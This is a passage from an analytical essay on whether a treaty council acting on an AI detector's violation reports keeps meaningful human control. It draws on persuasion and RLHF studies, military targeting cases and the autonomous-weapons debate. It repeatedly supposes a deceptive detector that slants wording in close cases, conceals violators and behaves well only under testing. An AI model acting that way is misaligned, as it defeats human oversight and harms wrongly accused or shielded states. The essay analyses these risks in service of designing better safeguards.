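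The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, where facts often can't settle the argument. A council deciding whether a site broke a limit could demand measurements instead of arguments, if the treaty gave it access to them.

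### Training a detector to win approval

A detector might learn to write persuasive reports without anyone intending it. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the model may learn to produce similar ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, using automatic stand-ins for human approval as the reward. They then gave people three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and from 47% to 70% in a second version of the task. For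 wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

Later work casts doubt on how general this is. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the earlier study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The automatic judge that scored the answers never saw the passages. The model could rarely work out the right answer, so it could raise its score mainly by sounding right. When they fixed these problems in one version of the question task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human readers.

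The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, but it also suggests when that might happen. Training a detector on the council's approval could resemble the faulty experiment, because the council often wouldn't know which sites had broken the limit and so couldn't reward accuracy. The evidence is mixed, though. When Chandna and colleagues put the faults back, the newer model learned very little, but it didn't trade accuracy for a higher score either. Training directly for persuasion is riskier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive on political issues also tended to make their claims less accurate.

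### When influence amounts to control

Premise 3 requires the detector's wording to settle outcomes, or at least to come close, and an average effect of a quarter or half a standard deviation sounds too small for that. How much it matters depends on how close the case is. Suppose each council member votes to act when the case seems strong enough, and framing adds a fixed amount to its apparent strength. If members' views follow a bell curve, the effects would be:

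| Members who would act after a neutral report | After a shift of 0.25 standard deviations | After a shift of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 10% | 15% | 22% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% |

Voting magnifies the effect in close cases, because every member reads the same report. If each member of a 15-member council that decides by majority has a 50% chance of voting to act, independently of the others, the council acts half the time. If a slanted report raises each member's chance to 60%, the council acts about 79% of the time. But if the report raises each member's chance from 10% to 15%, the council still acts in fewer than one in a thousand cases. Real members talk to each other and follow their governments' interests, so these figures are only illustrative.

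Framing is also stronger when the council has little time or no other source. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people could correct a misleading first impression because the reviews came afterwards. A council that must decide before inspectors return has only the first impression. Knowing the subject may not help much. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, less knowledgeable participants were somewhat more susceptible to the AI's extra persuasiveness. But *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), which collected 2,400 judgements of true and false claims, found that framing affected whether people accepted false claims only if they were more familiar with the topic.

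Outside the laboratory, machine advice has seldom changed decisions much. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, concludes that such advice has had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This comparison is limited, however, because judges hear from both sides and can read the file, and because the review covers recommendations in general, not their wording. Intelligence reports would be a closer comparison, but *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI research in that field, found no paper that measured whether AI support led to better decisions.

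The framing half of premise 3 is therefore weaker than the selection half. Wording can decide close cases when the council depends on one report, but it probably can't make the council punish a clearly innocent site or ignore a well-documented breach. A detector with its own aims might only need to influence the close cases. Suppose 10 of its 100 reports concern close cases, and slanted wording raises the council's chance of acting in each from 50% to 79%. That would change about three decisions in 100, too few to stand out in the council's overall record, but all three could concern the same country.

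## Military decisions based on machine-produced reports

Armed forces act on reports that machines help to produce, with a human making the final decision to use force. Their experience is the closest real evidence of how a treaty council might treat an AI's violation reports. The public cases are a biased sample, because a case usually becomes public when someone has made a terrible mistake or narrowly avoided one. They can therefore show how human review fails or succeeds, but not how often. Much of the evidence also comes from anonymous sources.

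### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, then called the operation off because the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

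The document closely resembled a violation report, since it named a party, alleged a forbidden activity and left the response to humans. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the fullest retelling of CNN's story, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding in the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of CNN's sources described armed personnel planning to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

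Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has reported what the analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against. It probably doesn't describe the people who planned the boarding, because they seem to have believed at the time that they were relying on a colleague. According to ynet, officials discovered that AI had helped to prepare the report only when they re-examined it shortly before the operation.

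Most discussions of rubber-stamping don't cover this case, because they assume that the enforcer knows a machine produced the report. Warning commanders not to trust AI too much would not have helped here. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the official format made a chatbot's guess look like finished intelligence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a crisis-simulation programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on claims without their uncertainty. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

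A treaty council would know that its reports came from a detector, but the ministers who instruct its members might not. If diplomats summarise a violation report in a briefing for their own government, the minister reads a document written by a person and has no particular reason to ask why the detector flagged a violation.

It is unclear how the error was caught. According to ynet, officials decided to look at the report more closely. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, and Keating writes that CNN did not explain how the error was discovered. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the safeguard, because a mandatory review before every boarding would probably catch the next false report too, whereas one person's last-minute doubt might not. No one has reported what the ship was carrying, so the description of the report as "entirely false" rests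 on a single source.

The incident also suggests that a council can take a serious risk by inspecting on weak evidence. Boarding the ship would have been a kind of inspection and would have settled what was in the hold, but it was dangerous because China had not agreed to it. One source thought the report "almost started a war". A low threshold for inspections, such as the 10% chance of a violation used earlier, makes sense only if the accused state has already accepted the inspectors' right to enter.

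### Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet, described it in April 2024 based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. They also said that officers often approved a marked person as a target after about 20 seconds, spent mainly on checking that the target was a man, and did not have to look at the raw intelligence.

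The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. That figure came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war. After the check, the army allowed much wider use of the lists. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The speed matters less than what the officers checked. Confirming that a target is a man can catch only women marked by mistake, so any man whom Lavender marked wrongly would have been approved automatically. If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, for instance, the check would leave more than 3,300 mistakes on the list.

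If the officers' account is right, psychology explains little of their reliance on the reports. Experiments on automation bias test people who are supposed to check the machine and don't. These officers worked under a policy that accepted a known error rate in exchange for speed, and even a more sceptical officer would not have had time to act on any doubts. Premise 2, that enforcers act on reports by default, can therefore be true because an institution has decided that they should.

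The Israeli military denied the account, stating that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people for analysts could fit both descriptions. It is also about practice, since officers could have ignored the rule in wartime.

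Later work has not resolved the dispute. Human Rights Watch examined Lavender and three other Israeli tools in September 2024 and warned that they appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but its criticism of the tools provides little evidence about how officers used them. Records of how long each approval took and how many names officers rejected would be much better evidence. Without them, the 20-second figure is best treated as testimony from several insiders that the military disputes. Keating repeats the rubber-stamp charge and the 10% error rate without mentioning the denial.

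### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 180, most of them children. Unnamed officials have told several news organisations that preliminary findings point to an American strike. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by early July the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings.

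The school stands on land that once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the correction was lost. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

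The Maven Smart System is an AI system made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to list and rank targets and choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary published in July, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

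#### Whether AI contributed

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that humans alone were at fault, citing former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign. A fixed site like the Minab compound would probably have been on a target list the military had built over decades, so nobody needed AI to find it. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet would have revealed the school. The Washington Post (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike.

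Bloomberg later attributed a larger role to AI, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. The headline is stronger than the text, which lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. The team responsible for preventing civilian harm at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

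According to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not flag the Minab file. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are accurate, staff were relying on a check that nobody had built. That would be an omission error, a form of automation bias, even though Maven worked as designed.

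These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Albergotti persuasively traces the error to people who failed to update a record years before Maven handled it. That does not explain why nobody caught the error, however, and a faster process can remove the chance to catch an old human mistake. Klare's account also makes the error's origin less certain. He describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he still calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

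Everyone quoted has an interest in where the blame falls. Officers may prefer to blame software, Palantir would rather blame the data, and officials who championed AI have reason to call the strike ordinary human error. The most defensible reading currently is that a human record was wrong, that the fast pace and thin staffing weakened review, and that misplaced reliance on Maven may have weakened it further.

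Nobody outside the investigation knows how much review took place. Albergotti explains that human reviewers would normally look over each target in the day or two before a strike and could request an automated comparison of satellite images if something seemed odd. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Military Times reported in March that members of Congress had asked whether a human verified the target.

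The head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon still said the incident was under investigation.

#### Adding another machine check

Palantir has since given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

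These changes address a real weakness, and a cross-check against public maps might well have saved the school. But an automated check can only compare the records it can reach, and the 2019 note was in a separate system, so re-examining the official database would not have found it. The change may also teach staff to expect warnings from Maven, and that expectation was reportedly part of the problem. A file with no warning will look safer than before, even when the relevant evidence is somewhere the software doesn't search. In the running example, a council could avoid this mistake only if it knew what the detector had not examined as well as what it had found.

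There is little reason yet to assume that the overall effect will be good. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American experiments with military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm.

### Older alarms: the Patriot batteries and Petrov

The pattern is older than modern AI. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radar sites. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed an American Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

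A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, a system that mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for an enemy missile will produce about as many false alarms as true ones. The treaty detector in the running example has the same base-rate problem.

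Stanislav Petrov is the usual counterexample, and Keating suggests that he is the sort of person people imagine when they ask for a "human in the loop". On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The later explanation was that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

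Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews for doubting the warning. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had not picked up any missiles, although they might still have been beyond its range. He recalled thinking the odds were about even that the warning was real.

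Petrov could decide not to report an attack without knowing that the machine was wrong, as long as he thought a 50% chance of an attack was too low for a report that might lead to nuclear retaliation. Likewise, a council that sets a high standard for severe action can decline to act on a detector's report without claiming to know that the report is wrong.

His reasoning would have helped less against a deceptive detector, which could have reported hundreds of missiles. None of the five cases involves a machine with an aim of its own, so they probably make human checks look more reliable than they would be against a deceptive machine.

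### What the caught errors had in common

Two of the false reports led to no use of force. Lavender's allegedly led to deaths many times, and the rest led to deaths.

| Case | Time for the decision | Evidence apart from the machine's verdict | Volume | Who would pay for a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown, but enough to launch aircraft | The manifest and the intelligence behind the report | One report | The crew, the boarding party and possibly both countries |
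| Lavender | About 20 seconds, according to unnamed officers | Raw intelligence that officers did not have to read | Up to 37,000 names | People in Gaza |
| Minab, 2026 | Minutes to build and vet lists, according to unnamed officials | Recent satellite images, a 2019 note and the internet | More than 1,000 targets in a day | Schoolchildren and staff |
| Patriot, 2003 | Very little | Identification signals and flight data, both unreliable | Few alarms among thousands of flights | Allied aircrews |
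| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | No radar confirmation, and an implausibly small attack | One alarm, five supposed missiles | Both countries, including his own |

More time to decide helps only if someone uses it to ask where a claim came from. Petrov had only minutes and rejected the machine's report, while the planners of the ship operation had enough time to launch aircraft before anyone examined the report closely.

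Almost all of the cases had contrary evidence, so its existence doesn't distinguish them either, but it didn't always reach the person deciding. Petrov already knew what a real attack should look like and could compare the alarm with that. The evidence about Minab was in public satellite images and an unconnected database, and to find it, somebody would have had to suspect that site among more than a thousand others.

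The volume of reports fits the pattern better. Both errors that people caught were single, extraordinary claims that officials could give their full attention. In the high-volume cases, commanders had adopted the machine because they wanted more targets than people could examine at the old pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that militaries are using such systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Carefully reviewing every target would defeat that purpose. The Patriot cases are an exception because each alarm was a separate event, but the crews feared that hesitating over a real missile would get people on their own side killed.

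The cases divide in a similar way by who would be harmed by a mistake. Acting on a false alarm about American missiles could have destroyed Petrov's own country, and boarding the wrong Chinese ship could have drawn the United States into a war with a nuclear power. The people who approved targets in Gaza and Iran faced much less of the harm from a mistake. There are only five cases, and high volume and harm to other people mostly occur together in them, so it is impossible to tell which matters more.

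A treaty council's position would usually be closer to Petrov's than to that of the officers who used Lavender. In the running example, it would receive perhaps 20 reports a year, and acting on a false one could provoke a powerful state. These are reasons to doubt that it would approve severe action by default, though the ship incident shows how far preparations can go before anyone checks.

The council's review would protect powerful states better than weak ones. If the detector falsely accuses a major power, every member of the council has a selfish reason to examine the evidence. If it falsely accuses a small state with few allies and no means of retaliation, the members can approve a penalty at little risk to themselves, so they will probably examine the evidence less carefully.

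## Meaningful human control in the autonomous weapons debate

Since 2013, diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued about what a human must contribute for a machine's attack to count as a human decision. Their usual standard is *meaningful human control*, which requires the human's role to be substantive and not only formal. The tests they developed for weapons are also the most detailed available for judging whether a council that acts on violation reports is actually making decisions.

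The tests give different results for different versions of the running example. A *verdict-only council* receives a yes or no from a sealed audit and votes on a penalty. An *open-file council* also receives the measurements and the accused state's reply, and can order an inspection before it votes. A *veto council* has 72 hours to block a penalty that otherwise takes effect automatically.

### Why pressing the button is not enough

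The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty provision requiring states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In early 2013 the British government promised that weapon systems would always be under human control. That April, Article 36 published *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in which it pressed the government to explain what such control would involve and called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

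The organisation gave more detail that November in *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The people responsible for an attack need to know about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why a particular object came up as a target. A human must start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

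Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the thinking behind meaningful human control in a 2016 paper for Article 36. Nearly everyone rejects a machine that applies force with no human control. But someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, isn't in substantive control either, since they have no basis for deciding when to refuse.

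The verdict-only council is in this position. Its members take a positive action when they vote, and their governments can hold them accountable, but they don't know why the detector flagged the site. The veto council could fail even with excellent information, because a penalty can begin without anybody deciding to impose it. Article 36 insists on control over individual attacks, which would also rule out a council that approved a year's penalties in a single vote. The open-file council passes if its members read the file.

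### Relying on tests instead of seeing the target

A demanding standard of meaningful human control would rule out many weapons that few people object to. Someone who launches a long-range missile, for example, often can't see the target and relies on intelligence gathered by others and on tests of how the missile behaves. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, raised this problem. Scharre had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments.

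Horowitz and Scharre therefore proposed three components of meaningful control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, well enough to ensure effective control.

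This is more favorable to the verdict-only council, because members who know the detector's error rates know something important about each verdict. In the earlier example, a report was 48% likely to be true, which was enough to justify an inspection but not a penalty. The same council could therefore have meaningful control over inspections but not over penalties.

The weak point is the reliance on testing. A missile doesn't fly differently because it is being tested, but an AI with its own aims might behave well only during tests. Council members would then wrongly believe that they were making an informed decision.

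### Sharkey's five levels of supervision

In "Staying in the Loop" (2016), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, starts from the psychological distinction between deliberate reasoning, which is slow and takes effort, and automatic reasoning, which is fast and suits routine tasks. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, favours what a person already believes and neglects missing evidence. Sharkey worries that people who supervise weapons will slip into it, and he sorts weapons into five levels by how much room they leave for deliberation.

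| Level | The human's role in an attack | Equivalent in treaty enforcement | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Members investigate a site using several sources before deciding whether to act | The ideal, if the human has full awareness of the situation and enough time |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program supplies | Members choose which reported sites to pursue, judging each one | Acceptable if the human really deliberates about each target |
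| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | Members vote on a penalty that the detector proposes | Unacceptable, because it invites automation bias |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack | Members have 72 hours to block a penalty | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Has no role | Chips slow down automatically when the detector reports a breach | Unacceptable |

The verdict-only council is at level 3, so Sharkey would reject it. Many arrangements that split detection from enforcement are also at level 3, if the detector recommends a response and humans only say yes or no. The objection to level 3 assumes that people will tend to approve what the machine recommends, but the evidence for this is mixed. The American bail judges described earlier had to approve or reject a program's recommendations, and they rejected more than half of its recommendations to detain.

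The levels also describe procedures, which can be a poor guide to how carefully people think. An open-file council may formally be voting on the detector's proposal, but if it has several weeks, a second source and an angry government contesting the charge, its members could easily deliberate as thoroughly as level 1 requires. A council that has to pick 20 sites from a list of 60 in one afternoon would be at level 2, but its members would probably be reasoning automatically.

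The case against level 4 is stronger because it doesn't depend on psychology. Suppose a 15-member council needs eight votes to act, and on one report six members favour a penalty, five oppose it and four are unsure and abstain. The penalty fails if the council must vote to approve it, but goes ahead if the council must vote to block it, even though the members' opinions are the same. The World Trade Organization has an extreme version of the blocking rule. It adopts a dispute panel's ruling unless every member, including the winning side, agrees to reject it, which has never happened.

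### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer the most developed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions, in the sense that matters for blame, when the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a whole system, including its machines, operators and surrounding institutions, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

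*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to ask whether the outcome would change if the reasons or facts were different. For example, would a penalised site have escaped the penalty if it had complied, and would penalties for medical research stop if the treaty's members agreed to exempt it?

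*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and how it might affect the world. This person must also understand that others can legitimately hold them responsible for what the system does.

Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. A council that approves every report from a very accurate detector could pass the tracking test, because the system still penalises violators and leaves innocent sites alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not object to this in principle, since they think people can have meaningful control over a system without operating it directly. But correct enforcement would then depend mostly on the detector rather than the council, which is close to the conclusion of the objection to splitting detection from enforcement.

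A deceptive detector fails the tracking test, since its reports respond to aims that none of the treaty's members share. Outsiders may not be able to tell that it fails, because the test depends on what the detector would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.

Tracking has one clear advantage over the other accounts because it covers reports the detector never sends. Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre, and Sharkey all ask what a human does before using force. If the detector hides five of the ten violators, nobody uses force against those five, so there is no decision to assess. Tracking, however, requires the system to respond to the reasons for which states made the treaty. A system that spares violators because the detector is protecting them doesn't do this, so it fails the test however carefully the council deliberates.

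It is harder to say whose reasons count when the council's members are rivals. Negotiators often leave a term vague because they disagree about it, so the reasons they wrote into the treaty may not answer the question. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) later ranked reasons by how directly they bear on a system's behaviour, from an operator's immediate intentions to the norms of a society. Their ranking helps to separate a council member's reason for voting from the purpose of the treaty, but it doesn't settle what the detector should do when two governments understand that purpose differently.

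Tracing may be easy to satisfy formally. It could be met even if the council's members know almost nothing about the detector, as long as one engineer at the company that built it understands it and accepts responsibility. That engineer might have no say in any penalty. Perhaps nobody qualifies, because the developers of large AI models often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

### Moral crumple zones

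Splitting understanding from authority also affects who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used case studies of accidents to develop the idea of a *moral crumple zone*, a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the human protects the technology.

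During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, not whether the valve had moved. Much of the public blame nevertheless fell on the operators. The verdict-only council relies on a similar instrument, since members learn from a sealed audit's "yes" what the software concluded but cannot see whether it was right.

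Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not Uber, which had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The driver had reportedly been watching a phone and so was not blameless, but Elish argues that the nearest human tends to get more blame than their share of control justifies. A handful of accidents can illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is.

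If the verdict-only council penalised an innocent site, the accused government would blame the members who voted for it, and the detector's developer could truthfully reply that humans had the final say. Governments and companies that would otherwise have to answer for the detector therefore have a reason to favour a weak human check. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap by adding to the tracking and tracing account the condition that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Under that condition, either the council would need access to the evidence or the developers and auditors would have to share responsibility for its mistakes.

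### What the draft rules cover

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft of 18 December, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons comply with international law. It says states should take measures including limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft's measures include training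 and understandable interfaces, but it contains no test of whether either works.

These rules would not apply to a treaty detector. The draft covers weapon systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human intervening in those tasks, and a detector that only sends reports doesn't engage anything. The draft also does not cover other decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a human then makes. It would not cover Lavender, since Israeli officers reportedly approved each target. A government could therefore avoid the rules by having software pick the targets and a person approve each one without checking it. The clause on automation bias would apply only to weapons that fire by themselves, so it would not protect against too much trust in a machine's list of targets.

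The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after changing the draft. According to a United Nations speech-recognition transcript of that day's meeting, the chair explained that the definition now depended on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what its designers meant it for. This seems to cover a weapon that could attack by itself even if its main purpose is something else, but it doesn't obviously cover software that has no weapon.

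The chair also distinguished between military planners choosing a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, and the system choosing targets by working out which objects belong to a category the planners have given it. Similarly, a council that tells the detector to audit 50 named sites has selected the sites itself, whereas one that asks for "any site that breaks the limit" has left the selection to the detector.

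Another change is relevant to the tracing condition. The December draft would have had states ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised paragraph required only that the capabilities and limitations *can* be understood. A detector could meet that standard with good enough design documents, even if no council member had ever read them.

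#### The clauses that disappeared

According to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards during roughly the last 15 hours of the talks. The Post relied on three unnamed sources and documents it reviewed. The deleted wording reportedly included requirements that weapons be predictable and reliable, that ethical considerations be taken into account, and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The verification requirement would have been the closest the report came to a rule about acting on a machine's findings.

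Statements on the record support part of this account. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a meeting held the following week to prepare for the treaty's November conference. There, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted losing measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Neither named the countries responsible. The American delegate praised the report for explaining why control and human judgement are necessary and how they relate to each other.

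#### The November conference

The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that the parties gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Campaigners were disappointed and called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

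The group previously had to list possible elements of an instrument, and it now has to draft one. But the instrument still needs consensus, so the governments that opposed a mandate for a binding treaty in 2026 can block such a treaty in 2028.

### What governments disagree about

Support for binding rules is broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of countries backing the draft as a basis for negotiations grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. By November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a new protocol. They mainly argue that the existing laws of war were written for human decisions about targets and don't settle how much of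 those decisions a machine may make.

Groups outside government have mostly kept the phrase "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross used it during the conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the expert group that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users' understanding of a system is a key part of that control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes a January consultation where some observers also wanted stronger wording on human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) treats the September report as a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, although the report doesn't fully reflect the progress in the talks.

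The United States prefers voluntary norms. Pentagon policy since 2012 has required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level to vary between weapons. A ship's defensive guns may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring a sailor to approve each shot could kill the crew without protecting any civilians. American officials argued in a 2018 paper for the expert group that what matters is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This is close to the tracking condition, except that the reasons that count are the commander's.

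The difficulty is that each government decides for itself what is appropriate and can change that decision. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons policy within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026).

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. Its delegate told the September meeting that human control is an important way of ensuring compliance with the law, but that states should choose its forms and methods. Russia also expects such weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. It is right that existing law covers autonomous weapons, but the rule against attacking civilians doesn't specify how long an officer should spend checking that a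 machine's target isn't a civilian. Turkey joined the consensus only after stating that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

Some scholars who share the campaigners' concerns find the phrase too vague. Rebecca Crootof argued in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the term is popular partly because governments can interpret it differently, and that any interpretation must at least respect existing humanitarian law. Article 36 had wanted a broad term that could start a discussion, and the term did start one. A treaty that merely required penalties to remain "under meaningful human control" would be similarly vague, and a government that favoured the detector's findings could say that any vote met the requirement.

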